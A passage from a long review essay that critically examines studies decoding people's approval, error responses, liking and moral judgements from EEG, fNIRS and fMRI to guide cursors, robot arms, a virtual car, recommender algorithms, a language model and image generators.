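| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

On the small grid, brain feedback closed 82 per cent of the performance gap between random movement and movement guided by perfect feedback. On the large grid, which was not used for calibration, it closed 88 per cent. The main article uses these figures to evaluate the decoder and gives no overall accuracy. On the small grid, the cursor reached the target 88 times and ran out of jumps seven times.

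The participants knew that the researchers were recording their EEG, but not that it was influencing the cursor, so their control was implicit in that sense. Their judgements were explicit, however, because the researchers had shown them the target and asked them to evaluate every jump. The host at the dinner party evaluates the robot without being asked, and the experiment doesn't show that a decoder would work as well on unprompted evaluations like hers.

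Zander Labs' *Harnessing the power of the human brain* calls the result a smart cursor that is "aware of our preferences". This description is generous, because the researchers had picked the corner and the participants had no reason to care about it after the session.

### Did the decoder detect valence or salience?

The cursor would have reached the target just as quickly if the decoder had detected some response other than approval that distinguished good jumps from bad ones. The main alternative is salience. The participants were probably watching the route to the target, so a jump along it landed where they were already paying attention. Good jumps were also rarer, and rare events tend to produce stronger brain responses whatever people think of them. From a point in the middle of the grid, at most one of the eight directions led straight to the target, while up to three led at least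 135 degrees away from it.

The average size of the response changed steadily with how far off course the cursor had jumped, though it didn't clearly differ among jumps more than about 120 degrees off. This suggests that the response did more than mark that something had gone wrong. But attention also varies by degree, so the response could still reflect how much attention each jump drew.

Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues (2019), in *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, designed a new version of the task to separate the effects of salience and valence. In data from eight initial participants, they found that both contributed to the signal. The sample is very small, and they describe the results in the subtitle only as "first indications". The programme of the Neuroadaptive Technology Conference (2022) lists a later study by the same group whose title adds a third influence,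 "serial dependency", meaning that the reaction to one event depends on the events before it.

A mixed signal was good enough for the cursor because salience and valence were correlated on the grid, but elsewhere they often are not. If a guest at the dinner announces her engagement, the host's reaction will be strong and entirely pleased. A decoder that relied partly on salience might group that reaction with the responses to good jumps or to bad ones, depending on which kind of jump had been more striking during calibration.

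Researchers who study gambling have run into the same difficulty. Mulligan and Hajcak examined the *reward positivity*, an EEG response that is larger after people win money than after they lose it. Some data suggested that it marks any salient outcome, good or bad. But all the earlier tests had compared expected outcomes with unexpected ones, so Mulligan and Hajcak used a gambling task in which the outcomes were equally likely. The cursor's calibration lacked this control. *Reward, salience, and agency in event-related potentials for appetitive and aversive contexts* (Stewardson and Sambrook, 2021) uses "salience" to cover both how important an event is and how unexpected it is, so making outcomes equally likely controls only for unexpectedness.

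The DFG project on the limits of implicit control, which included the 2019 study, reached a more confident conclusion. According to its final report, the project demonstrated that "subjective value judgements can be decoded from brain activity" without the person's awareness, and identified separate brain areas involved in them. In the cursor studies, a value judgement means judging a cursor jump as good or bad, which is much narrower than a judgement about hospitality or respect. The limits emphasised in the report mostly concern the user's control. According to the report, people cannot choose when to feel an emotion and cannot stop a computer from detecting and using it, which makes consent a serious problem.

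The project's original proposal to the DFG also included a more informative test, in which participants would steer the cursor towards a target they had chosen themselves. Only the participant would have known the target, so the system would have had to infer it. The summary of the final report includes no result for this test.

### Turning an error response into a reward

The cursor learned only from the decoder. A robot in training usually also has a *task reward*, such as a point for putting an object in the right place. These rewards are often *sparse*. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never put a can in the right place, so it receives almost no reward and has little to learn from. Engineers can instead use a *dense* reward, which also gives credit for partial progress, but they have to design one for every task. Error-related potentials could provide the missing feedback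 if a person watched the arm and reacted to its mistakes as it moved.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined the two kinds of reward like this:

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

Here r_env is the task reward, p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer saw the latest action as an error, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. When p is 0.5, the decoder favors neither possibility and the brain term is zero. With α = 0.3, a p of 0.9 subtracts 0.12 from the reward and a p of 0.1 adds 0.12. The brain term is useful because it arrives at every step, while the task reward changes only when the arm succeeds or hits something. This is also a reason to keep α small, since over hundreds of steps the decoder's mistakes can add up to more than the reward for completing the task.

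The researchers tested the formula on a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to reach an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal. They tried five values of α and compared them with the task reward alone:

| α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

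With a weight of 0.3, the brain signal raised the success rate from 22 to 37 per cent. The real gain may well be smaller, because the spread around each average is larger than the average itself and 0.3 was the best of five weights tried on the same task. At 0.5 the arm did worse than with no brain signal, though it also had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues think that strong feedback made it overcautious. They also conclude that small and moderate weights consistently reduced collisions, but by their own averages, collisions increased at 0.1 and 0.2.

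An earlier study from the same university reported a more dramatic improvement. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had a simulated arm pick up a red can and put it on a mark without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Late in training, the arm with a sparse reward succeeded in 0 per cent of its attempts. With the brain signal added it succeeded in 39 per cent, and with a dense reward for staying close to an ideal path, in 54 per cent. The decoders were mostly between 70 and 90 per cent accurate. (The thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* describes the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.)

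This study used 1 − p as the brain reward, and the arm learned best with the largest weight tested, 0.7. In the later study, performance declined once the weight exceeded 0.3. Engineers would therefore have to find a suitable weight for each new task and reward formula, which reduces the advantage over designing a dense reward.

No one watched the simulated arm in either study. Both used a public dataset of EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. As each arm trained, software fed these recordings to the decoder as if they were reactions to that arm. Neither paper explains how the software matched recordings to actions. If it played a recording of someone noticing an error whenever the arm did something wrong, then a program had already labeled the arm's actions as right or wrong, and the brain data only added noise to those labels. If it played the recordings in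 their original order, the reward was unrelated to what the arm was doing.

The arm could not have learned anyone's opinion of its movements in either study. Kim, Shin and Lee suggest that error signals let a robot infer people's unspoken wish for it to keep a comfortable distance from obstacles, but the 12 people never saw this arm or the lemon. At most, the two studies show that a reward about as noisy as a real decoder's output can still help a robot learn when the task reward is sparse.

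### Feedback from blood flow

fNIRS is too slow for judging single movements. But it tolerates physical movement better than EEG does, and a group at Tufts University is investigating whether it can show how well a machine is doing over several seconds. The group calls its planned system NEURO-LOOP.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people during three tasks. In one, a robot arm had to put a cube on a mark. The other two were simple video games: *Lunar Lander*, where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, and *Flappy Bird*, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In some sessions, participants did the task themselves. In others, they watched a program that performed well at first, then began making bad choices at a random moment. The decoder's task was to estimate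 how good the performance was from a few seconds of the signal.

The researchers measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases that it detects. A perfect decoder scores 1. Decoders trained and tested on the same group of people averaged 0.67 for telling good play from bad, against 0.50 for guessing. With three levels of play, they scored 0.46, against 0.33 for guessing. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, reported corresponding scores of about 0.77 and 0.72 for one type of decoder. The later paper balanced the numbers of good and bad examples, which may explain part of the drop.

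The decoder did no better than guessing on people whose data it had not been trained on. Its score for telling good play from bad averaged about 0.49 across the six combinations of task and role. When the researchers added a fifth of the new person's data to the training set, the average rose to about 0.55. The abstract describes this gain of about 0.06 as a 17 per cent improvement, which makes it sound larger than it is.

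Differences between people's brains may explain why the decoder performed so poorly on new people. The score of 0.67 may also be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of five to seven seconds, each starting a second or two after the last, so neighbouring stretches contain mostly the same data. If they divided these stretches at random between training and testing, the test set would have contained near-copies of the training examples. Testing the decoder on a new person avoids this problem.

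No machine learned anything from the participants' reactions in the 2025 study. The group took that step in July 2026, using recordings. In Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, a simulated arm learned to pick up and place a cube with the help of data from 21 people who had earlier watched or operated such an arm. The researchers compared three ways of using the decoder's output:

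- *Reward:* they adjusted the reward for each recorded action, much as Kim and colleagues did.
- *Priority:* they changed how often the learning algorithm revisited each recorded action.
- *Q-value:* they adjusted the algorithm's estimate of how much reward an action would eventually bring.

As a baseline, an arm learned from the same recorded actions without the brain data. Changing the Q-values clearly helped, changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the rewards made almost no difference. The paper shows these gains as learning curves averaged over five runs but doesn't quantify the improvement. The brain data helped only near the start of training, until the arm was succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts.

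The reward method's failure is surprising, because the robot-arm studies with EEG had relied on it. The learning algorithm may be part of the reason. It learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the cube ended up as if that had been the goal, so sparse rewards are less of a problem and extra ones are less necessary.

To check that the brain data were responsible for the gains, Santaniello and colleagues flipped some of the decoder's outputs at random. The gains shrank as they flipped more, which shows that the accuracy of the labels mattered. But the decoder had learned from labels that a program produced by comparing the arm's actions with near-optimal ones. The same program could have given the arm those labels directly, without errors or a headset. The decoder had also trained on recordings from the same people whose brain data later guided the arm, so the result is only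 weak evidence of how well it would work for someone new.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic problem, that their labels may not match what the participants thought. They assumed that people approve of near-optimal play and disapprove of everything else. But some of the 2025 participants described watching the two video games as "boring", and a bored person may well enjoy a crash that the researchers assumed they would disapprove of.

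### A car that slows down for what its passenger likes

In all these tasks, the right action is the same whoever is watching. In a self-driving car, it can depend on the passenger, because one may want to linger over something that another would rather drive past. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) went beyond correcting a machine's errors and set out to train a virtual car to learn what its passenger finds interesting. A company named BRAIQ partly funded the study.

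The car followed another vehicle down a straight road, with objects visible in some of the alleys on either side. It received a reward of +1 for staying 5 to 60 metres behind the other vehicle and −10 for leaving that range. It also received +3 near an object that the system classified as interesting and −1 near any other object. The car could therefore get more reward by slowing down beside the interesting objects, provided it didn't fall too far behind.

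The system combined EEG with the person's pupil size and how long they looked to work out which objects interested them. Image-recognition software then compared the objects with one another, removed likely mistakes from the list of interesting ones, and added similar objects that the person had never seen. If someone reacted to a few grand pianos, the system could classify all the other grand pianos without further brain data. This is a simple version of the generalisation that the household robot would need.

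For eight of the ten participants, the car learned to keep interesting objects in view about 20 per cent longer on average. It did not learn to do this from random classifications. For the other two participants, the decoder was too poor for the car to learn. For one of them, the system recognised every interesting object but also classified 99 per cent of the uninteresting ones as interesting. The car's expected reward was therefore 3 beside an interesting object and about 2.96 beside any other, which gave it almost no basis for treating them differently. For a participant with a good decoder, these rewards were about 2.34 and −0.95.

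None of the ten people rode in the car while it learned, because the training would have taken many hours. Their brain data came from an earlier experiment, and the car didn't learn directly from those recordings either. Its feedback was simulated. Near each object, a program randomly gave the right or wrong reward, with the same error rates as a given person's decoder.

The earlier experiment also limits what "interesting" can mean here. Participants travelled through virtual streets and counted objects in a category the researchers had assigned to them, such as grand pianos. Someone who dislikes pianos would have counted them just as carefully, and the system looked for the *P300*, an EEG response that occurs when something captures attention. Shih and colleagues describe their result as the first demonstration that such a system can bring a user's preferences into an AI's behaviour. They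 showed how a machine could use a person's interests once it knew them, but these interests came from the participants' instructions.

### Goals that somebody else has chosen

In all these experiments the researchers chose the goal, whether it was the corner of the grid, the place for the can or the category to count. This let them label the decoder's training examples, but it also meant that the machines were learning how well an action served a goal that the participant had accepted for the session.

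The cursor's user model has little to do with a participant's lasting concerns. When the target is in the south-west corner, she reacts well to jumps towards the south-west. If the target then moves to the north-east, she reacts badly to the same jumps a minute later. The cursor has to discard its model and start again, because the model described only what she was trying to do at the time. A model of her values would have to remain useful when her goals changed.

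Learning what someone is trying to do is still worthwhile, because much of what people want from a household robot is competent help with jobs they have already given it. If the host asks the robot to lay the table, a decoder that detects her reaction to a fork on the wrong side could save her from correcting the robot herself. The best evidence here that this could work comes from the experiment in which 16 people steered the cursor in a closed loop, although laying a table is far more complicated than moving around a grid.

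But error signals can help a machine pursue any goal, good or bad. A burglar who watches his robot open a safe will notice when it turns the dial the wrong way, and his reactions would train it to open safes better.

An experiment on values would need cases in which the robot succeeds at the task but the person still objects. For example, a robot might set the table perfectly for dessert but appall the host by taking plates from guests who are still eating. None of these studies included such a case, so they don't show whether a decoder would detect the robot's success or the host's disapproval.

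## Can brain responses show what a person likes?

The passengers in the virtual car looked out for grand pianos because the researchers had told them to, but liking is more personal. If three guests each bring a dessert, nobody can work out from a rule which one the host will enjoy most. A system that could identify it from her brain activity would learn something that only she knows.

Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain registers how much people like things, sometimes even when nobody has asked them. But nearly all of this evidence comes from fMRI, and a headset has to rely on EEG.

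### Where the brain registers value

The two regions that matter most are the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, and the *ventral striatum*, which is deep inside the brain. Both tend to become more active the more a person values what they are looking at.

To measure how much a person values something, researchers often use an auction in which the best strategy is to bid truthfully. A participant names the most she would pay for a snack, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the snack at that price. Suppose the snack is worth €2 to her. If she bids €3 and the price is €2.50, she pays too much, and if she bids €1 and the price is €1.50, she misses a bargain. Her best bid is therefore €2. *Economic value in the Brain* (2023) pools brain-imaging studies that used this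 auction. Activity rose with people's bids most consistently in the left vmPFC, but also in the ventral striatum and in parts of the right frontal lobe and insula.

The same regions respond to very different things. When people in a scanner made real purchases, activity in one area of the vmPFC tracked the value of food, other goods and gambles. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) adds smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes to these. It also describes an experiment in which activity in the back part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which people would trade money for the sight of an attractive face. Many neuroscientists conclude that the brain has a *common currency*, a single scale on which a person can compare a slice of cake with an extra hour of sleep.

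*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions this idea, while *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) defends it and calls the evidence "broad and convergent". If the idea is right, a machine would in principle need to read only one quantity to compare the host's desserts with her sleep. It would still have to measure that quantity, and the evidence consists mostly of correlations over many items. These correlations can be strong enough to detect in individuals. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023) reports activity that tracked liking for works of art in all six people scanned. But finding a correlation over a long series of paintings is much easier than telling whether someone likes a painting from a single response.

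### Valuation when nobody asks

The host isn't rating anything at dinner, so the robot needs her brain to register value while she is doing something else. *An automatic valuation system in the human brain* (Lebreton et al., 2009) tested whether this happens. People in a scanner looked at faces, houses and paintings and rated either how pleasant each picture was or how old it was. They then saw the pictures in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Parts of the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active for the pictures that people later preferred, even when they had been judging age.

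This is the best support that neuroscience offers for learning preferences implicitly. In a later experiment, *Absence of covert face valuation in Autism* (2021), participants either rated how much they liked each item or estimated its age or size. The same regions tracked liking in both tasks, but less strongly when people were distracted by estimating age or size. The relationship also held when the researchers used ratings from a second visit a month later, which suggests that the activity reflected fairly stable tastes rather than a passing mood.

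Autistic participants showed no such unprompted valuation of faces, although the two groups did not differ significantly when the researchers pooled faces with other items. A machine that depends on unprompted reactions may therefore learn less about some people than about others.

### What reaches the scalp

Electrodes on the scalp pick up large groups of neurons that fire together and point in a similar direction, because their electrical fields add up. In the ventral striatum, the neurons point in many directions, so their fields largely cancel out, and the region is far from any electrode. Neurons in the vmPFC are better aligned, but the region lies on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, so its signal reaches the scalp weakened and mixed with activity from closer areas.

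An EEG decoder for liking therefore has to rely mainly on processes nearer the brain's surface that accompany liking, rather than on the activity that the fMRI studies describe. Examples are paying attention to something and recognising it as what one was looking for. The decoder can work well as long as these processes occur together with liking, just as salience was good enough to guide the cursor.

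### Decoding which faces people find attractive

Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, tried to decode personal taste from EEG. Thirty-one people looked at 240 computer-generated faces, which nobody could recognise. The faces appeared two per second in runs of 60, and participants made a mental note of each one they found attractive. After each run, they estimated how many they had noted. At the end of each of three blocks, they clicked on the faces they had found attractive, so every face received a score from 0 to 3 for the number of blocks in which a participant clicked on it.

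The average brain response grew with the score. About 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, the response towards the front of the head averaged 0.2 millionths of a volt for faces with a score of 0 and 1.2 for those with a score of 3. A slightly later response further back also grew with the score. This later response resembles the P300, which the piano study also used, and Davis and colleagues note that mentally counting things makes the P300 larger. Their participants were keeping count, so the decoder may have detected that a face was one to count, and it might detect much less in someone who was not counting. But unlike the people counting pianos, these participants decided for themselves which faces to count, so the response did carry information about their taste.

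The researchers trained separate decoders for each person and measured their *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Decoders that used linear discriminant analysis, as in the cursor experiment, had an RMSE of 0.35, compared with 0.41 for a neural network and 0.53 for random guessing. The linear discriminant decoders beat random guessing for 28 of the 31 people.

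But comparing the decoders with random guessing makes them look much better than they were, because random guessing is a weak baseline. If the real ratings have a standard deviation σ, random guesses with the same average and spread have an RMSE of √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.41σ. Their RMSE of 0.53 therefore implies that σ was about 0.37. Always predicting the average rating, without using the brain data, would give an RMSE of about 0.37 too. By this measure, the better decoder hardly improved on a constant guess, and the neural network did worse. Both may have learned more than this suggests, because RMSE penalises large errors heavily, so predictions far from the average can score badly even when they are right more often than chance.

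### Predicting reactions to faces a person hasn't rated

Davis and colleagues then used the decoded reactions for *collaborative filtering*, the method film services use to recommend films that people with similar taste have enjoyed. They put the decoders' estimates in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each face. Some cells were empty, and the algorithm had to fill them in.

One way to do this is *matrix factorisation*, which describes every person and every face by a short list of numbers. With two numbers each, the prediction for person u and face i is:

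predicted liking = p_u1 × q_i1 + p_u2 × q_i2

The algorithm adjusts the numbers until its predictions match the cells already filled. Suppose it ends up with (0.9, 0.1) for Anna and (0.2, 0.8) for Ben. For a face described by (1, 0), it predicts 0.9 for Anna and 0.2 for Ben. If Anna has never reacted to a face, but other people's reactions place it at (0.5, 0.5), the algorithm predicts 0.5 for her. The numbers have no meaning assigned in advance, though the first might turn out to relate to beards.

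The researchers tried three methods: factorisation with ten numbers, averaging over similar people or faces, and a neural network that learns its own rule for combining the lists. They emptied between 10 and 75 per cent of the cells and predicted the ratings the participants had given those faces. With 10 per cent empty, the neural network had an RMSE of 0.29, factorisation 0.34 and averaging 0.35. All three beat random guessing. According to Davis and colleagues, they also came close to the same algorithms' results when trained on the participants' clicks instead of their EEG.

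The neural network's predictions were better than those of the individual decoders for 29 of the 31 people, so combining noisy brain data from many people can improve on predictions made from one person's data alone. But people partly agree about which faces are attractive, so an algorithm could do well by predicting each face's general popularity. Davis and colleagues didn't compare their results with this simple baseline, so it is unclear how much the algorithm learned about anybody's individual taste. If the host disliked the music that most people enjoy at a party, a robot that had learned only what is generally popular would play it to her anyway.

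Davis and colleagues trained their decoders on participants' clicks and tested them against those clicks, even though they present brain data as a way to avoid relying on ratings and clicks, which they consider biased and indirect signs of what people "really" prefer. Any disagreement between the brain data and the clicks counted as a decoder error. The test could therefore show that a decoder reproduces what people report, but not that it identifies their preferences more accurately than their own reports do.

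### Training a language model on readers' brain activity

If EEG can reveal which of two texts somebody prefers, it could replace the comparisons people make in RLHF. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tested this idea with existing EEG and eye-movement recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews.

The readers judged whether each reviewer was being positive, negative or neutral, but were not asked which sentences they liked. Harada and Oseki used the sentences' existing sentiment labels to make 3,640 pairs, in which a positive sentence always counted as "preferred" to a neutral or negative one. The decoder therefore learned to recognise the sentiment of a sentence, which may not match the reader's preference. A reader may well enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than bland praise for a good one.

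The decoder was a version of the language model Llama 3 that received the text of each sentence together with EEG measurements for every word. For comparison, the researchers also trained it on the text alone and on the text with random noise in place of the EEG:

| Input | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text and noise | 75.4% |
| Text only | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |

Adding EEG to the text raised the decoder's score by 3.6 percentage points over text alone. This is a better measure of what EEG contributes than the 7.5-point gap between EEG and noise, because adding noise made the decoder worse. Harada and Oseki report no result for EEG without text, so most of the decoder's success may come from a language model's ability to recognise a favourable review.

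They then used the decoder's rankings to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. Their method, *direct preference optimisation*, trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, without a separate reward model. Human ratings were available for only 47 of the sentences, so they used the same 506 pairs for every version to make the comparison with explicit feedback fair. GPT-4o judged which of two outputs was more positive. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the one trained with explicit human ratings, or slightly better.

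The feedback could make little difference on this task because more than 70 per cent of the untrained model's reviews were already positive. The training also taught the model to be enthusiastic, which is not the same as writing what the 12 readers would like to read. Given the opening of a scathing review, including a question about whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the fully trained model wrote "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film.

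Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) also found a small benefit with these recordings. In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, they used EEG to influence which words a language model gives weight to, and its reading comprehension results improved by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. They confirmed that the gain came from the match between the EEG and the words by testing shuffled recordings. This is a stricter control than noise because shuffled EEG keeps every property of real EEG except that match.

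A more direct test of EEG as feedback had a negative result. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contains EEG recorded from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that process images and text, and decided which was better. The EEG contained some information about these choices, but adding it to existing reward models did not improve their predictions of people's preferences. Real EEG did outperform noise, and the researchers take this as a sign that it may provide complementary information. As the film reviews show, though, a model can outperform one given noise without outperforming one given nothing extra. The people in this study were also comparing answers on purpose, so they could have reported their choices by pressing a button.

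### Improving an image until the viewer is satisfied

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to guide a model without retraining it. They want to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as some people with the motor neurone disease ALS, but their participants were healthy.

Ten people each judged 130 images. They read a prompt, such as a request for seven ice cubes and three coins, looked at the image a model had produced from it, and rated the result as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The best decoder, a large EEG model pretrained on other recordings, distinguished brain responses to the two kinds of image with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A much simpler method reached 78 per cent.

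Two features of the design probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked for every rating twice and discarded the images that people rated inconsistently, so the decoder never had to handle cases where someone was undecided. They also analysed the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. Without a button press, the system would need another way to find the right moment. Brain activity from preparing to press the button could also have helped the decoder, but electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed little, and accuracy peaked more than a second before the press.

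In the complete system, the decoder estimates whether the viewer is satisfied with each image. If the viewer seems dissatisfied, a language model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt for another attempt, up to five times. The brain signal shows only whether something is wrong, so the language model has to work out what the problem is, such as two coins instead of three.

The final images were better than the first attempts with all seven image generators tested. According to five human raters, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65 to 92 per cent with GPT-4o's generator, and from 3 to 28 per cent with the older Stable Diffusion XL. This could be because rewriting improved the images, or because the decoder stopped the process at a good moment.

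A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the decoder's selection. Suppose rewriting had no effect, so that every new image from GPT-4o had the same 65 per cent chance of being satisfactory, and the decoder was right 80 per cent of the time. Each attempt would have a 52 per cent chance (0.65 × 0.8) of producing a satisfactory image that the decoder accepts, and a 7 per cent chance (0.35 × 0.2) of producing an unsatisfactory one that it accepts by mistake. About 88 per cent of the accepted images would then be satisfactory, so selection by such a decoder could account for most of the improvement with GPT-4o. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives at most 12 per cent of accepted images as satisfactory, so rewriting probably accounted for much of the improvement there.

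An experiment could settle the matter by stopping at random in some trials and letting people press a button in others. Zhang and colleagues compared the results only with the first image. They argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that the EEG was guiding the model, but a language model that keeps correcting its own mistakes could produce the same pattern even if no one were viewing the images. *MindPilot* (2026), which also uses EEG to guide image generation, included a task in which images were meant to influence people's emotions, but it used participants' ratings instead of their EEG for that task.

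### Reactions that nobody asked for

To be useful to the household robot, a decoder would have to work with new people and new things on new days, and without anyone telling the person to evaluate what they see. The three EEG studies with the most detailed results fall short in different places:

| | Davis and colleagues | Harada and Oseki | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | No, each person had their own decoder | No, the test divided up sentences, not readers | Accuracy still "limited" without personal calibration |
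| New items | Partly: the algorithm predicted hidden ratings of faces that the person had already seen | Yes, new sentences | Yes, each image was different |
| New days | No, about 25 minutes in one session | Not tested | Not tested, about 90 minutes in one session |
| Instruction | Note the attractive faces | Work out the reviewer's sentiment | Rate each image |

The last row describes the most serious problem for learning from spontaneous reactions. Telling people to evaluate items makes them form opinions about things they might otherwise have ignored. At the dinner party, for example, the host may not have an opinion about the background music until somebody asks her. The instruction also gives the items people like a special role in the task, which strengthens responses such as the P300.

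Researchers could test this with EEG by adapting Lebreton and colleagues' experiment. They would record people judging the age of paintings, decode how much each person likes each painting, and compare the results with the paintings people choose to take home. None of the three EEG studies did anything similar. The fMRI results give some reason to expect a signal, but a weaker one that comes from regions EEG measures poorly.

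The signal would also have to offer some advantage over signals that are easier to collect. For example, the way people move a mouse while reading a chatbot's answers already helps to predict which answer they prefer, and recording it requires no electrodes.

This doesn't have to be an obstacle for someone who can't speak or move, because they can evaluate an image on purpose and use the decoder to communicate their judgment. But the host can press a button, so a system that needs her to rate every scene in her head would save her only the button press.

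## Can brain responses show what a person thinks is wrong?

The host can dislike a dessert without thinking that bringing it was wrong. Suppose a guest boasts that a cashier gave him €50 too much in change and that he kept it. The host thinks this was dishonest but says nothing. A robot that could detect this judgment from her EEG would learn something about her values, as long as it could distinguish her reaction from that of another guest who thinks the man was just lucky.

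Average EEG responses differ between things people find morally acceptable and things they find unacceptable, but attempts to detect the difference in a single response have mostly failed.

### Opposite convictions, same statements

Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009), in *Right or Wrong?*, recorded EEG from two groups of Dutch men as they filled in an attitude survey. Twenty-one belonged to a strict Christian party, which only men could join at the time. The other 22 were not religious and voted for parties with the opposite programme. The men read statements one word at a time and rated how far they agreed. The 90 critical statements had two versions that differed in one word, such as "I think euthanasia is an acceptable/unacceptable course of action", and each man saw only one version of each.

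Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the reader's judgment from the effect of the word itself. "Acceptable" clashes with the strict Christians' view of euthanasia, and "unacceptable" clashes with the other group's view. The two groups showed the same pattern of brain responses to opposite versions of the statement, which would not happen if the brain were simply responding to negative words. The survey also included control statements in which the word came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", so readers had nothing to disagree with yet when they reached the word. The difference in responses disappeared in these statements.

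A word that clashed with the reader's values changed the EEG in three periods:

- Between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the word appeared, the voltage was slightly more positive.
- Around 400 milliseconds it was more negative. This is the N400, the same response to a mismatch as in the augmented reality study. In reading, a typical trigger is a sentence about a man who takes his coffee "with cream and dog".
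- Between 500 and 650 milliseconds it was more positive again. Van Berkum and colleagues identify this as a *late positive potential*, which follows emotionally charged words and pictures and tends to be larger for unpleasant ones.

Neither the N400 nor the late positive potential is specific to morality. The researchers give three possible explanations for the N400. The men may not have expected the word, or the clash may have caught their attention and made them process the word more thoroughly. The sentence may also have made less sense to them, if part of what something means to a person is whether it is good or bad. The researchers also leave open whether the responses came from deep moral values or from more superficial attitudes, such as dislike of the kind of people who hold the opposite view.

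The men in this experiment had to judge every statement. Leuthold, Kunkel and colleagues (2015), in *Online processing of moral transgressions*, asked people only to read short stories. In one story, for example, a woman accepts an invitation either from her dying grandfather or from her boss, a married father of three who is making advances to her. The late positive potential was larger after the unacceptable behaviour. This task is closer to the host's situation, because the host hears the guest's story without having to rate it.

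### From an average to a single reaction

Each of the three differences in the Dutch experiment was only about half a millionth of a volt. The researchers could detect them because they averaged roughly 1,300 responses of each kind. These included only strong opinions that matched the outlook of the man's group.

Suppose that individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 5 millionths of a volt. If they are independent, the difference between the two averages, each taken over 1300 responses, has a standard error of 5 × √(2/1300), or about 0.2, so a difference of 0.5 can be detected. With only one response, the best method is to check which average it is closer to. This is correct with probability Φ(0.5/(2 × 5)) = Φ(0.05), or about 52 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

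A decoder can combine many electrodes and time windows, so single-trial decoding may still be possible despite the small average differences. It will probably be harder for mild opinions, because the differences shrank to about a third of a millionth of a volt when Van Berkum and colleagues included moderate answers. The host's disapproval of a badly timed laundry announcement is probably moderate at most.

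### Pictures of wrongdoing

In her 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards real-world applicability of Neuroadaptive Technologies*, Andreeßen tried to decode single moral reactions to photographs. Four people looked at 300 pictures while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. A much larger group had already rated the pictures. A hundred pictures showed something immoral, another hundred were unpleasant but morally neutral, and the rest were neutral in both respects. The second hundred were included to show whether a decoder was detecting immorality or just unpleasantness. Andreeßen didn't ask the participants for moral judgements. Instead, after every 15 to 20 pictures, she asked which one they associated most with a particular emotion, such as joy or disgust.

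Her decoder used the same method as the one in the cursor experiment, with 14 time windows instead of eight. She then applied the same method to the recordings from the two earlier reading experiments. Guessing would be right half the time, and she reports error rates, which correspond to these accuracies:

| Recordings | Distinction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, 4 people | Immoral or neutral | 50% |
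| Pictures, 4 people | Unpleasant or neutral | 53% |
| Pictures, 4 people | Immoral or unpleasant | 50% |
| Dutch survey, 21 strict Christians | Acceptable or objectionable | 53% |
| Dutch survey, 22 non-religious men | Acceptable or objectionable | 48% |
| Short stories, 24 people | Acceptable or objectionable | 50% |

Andreeßen concludes that current methods can't reliably distinguish a user's moral evaluations using a single brain response. The picture experiment is weak evidence for this, because the decoder couldn't distinguish unpleasant pictures from neutral ones either. Emotional pictures usually have a clear effect on the average EEG, so four people and this decoder may not have been enough to detect any evaluation. The other recordings are stronger evidence, because they come from more people and their averages had shown a moral difference.

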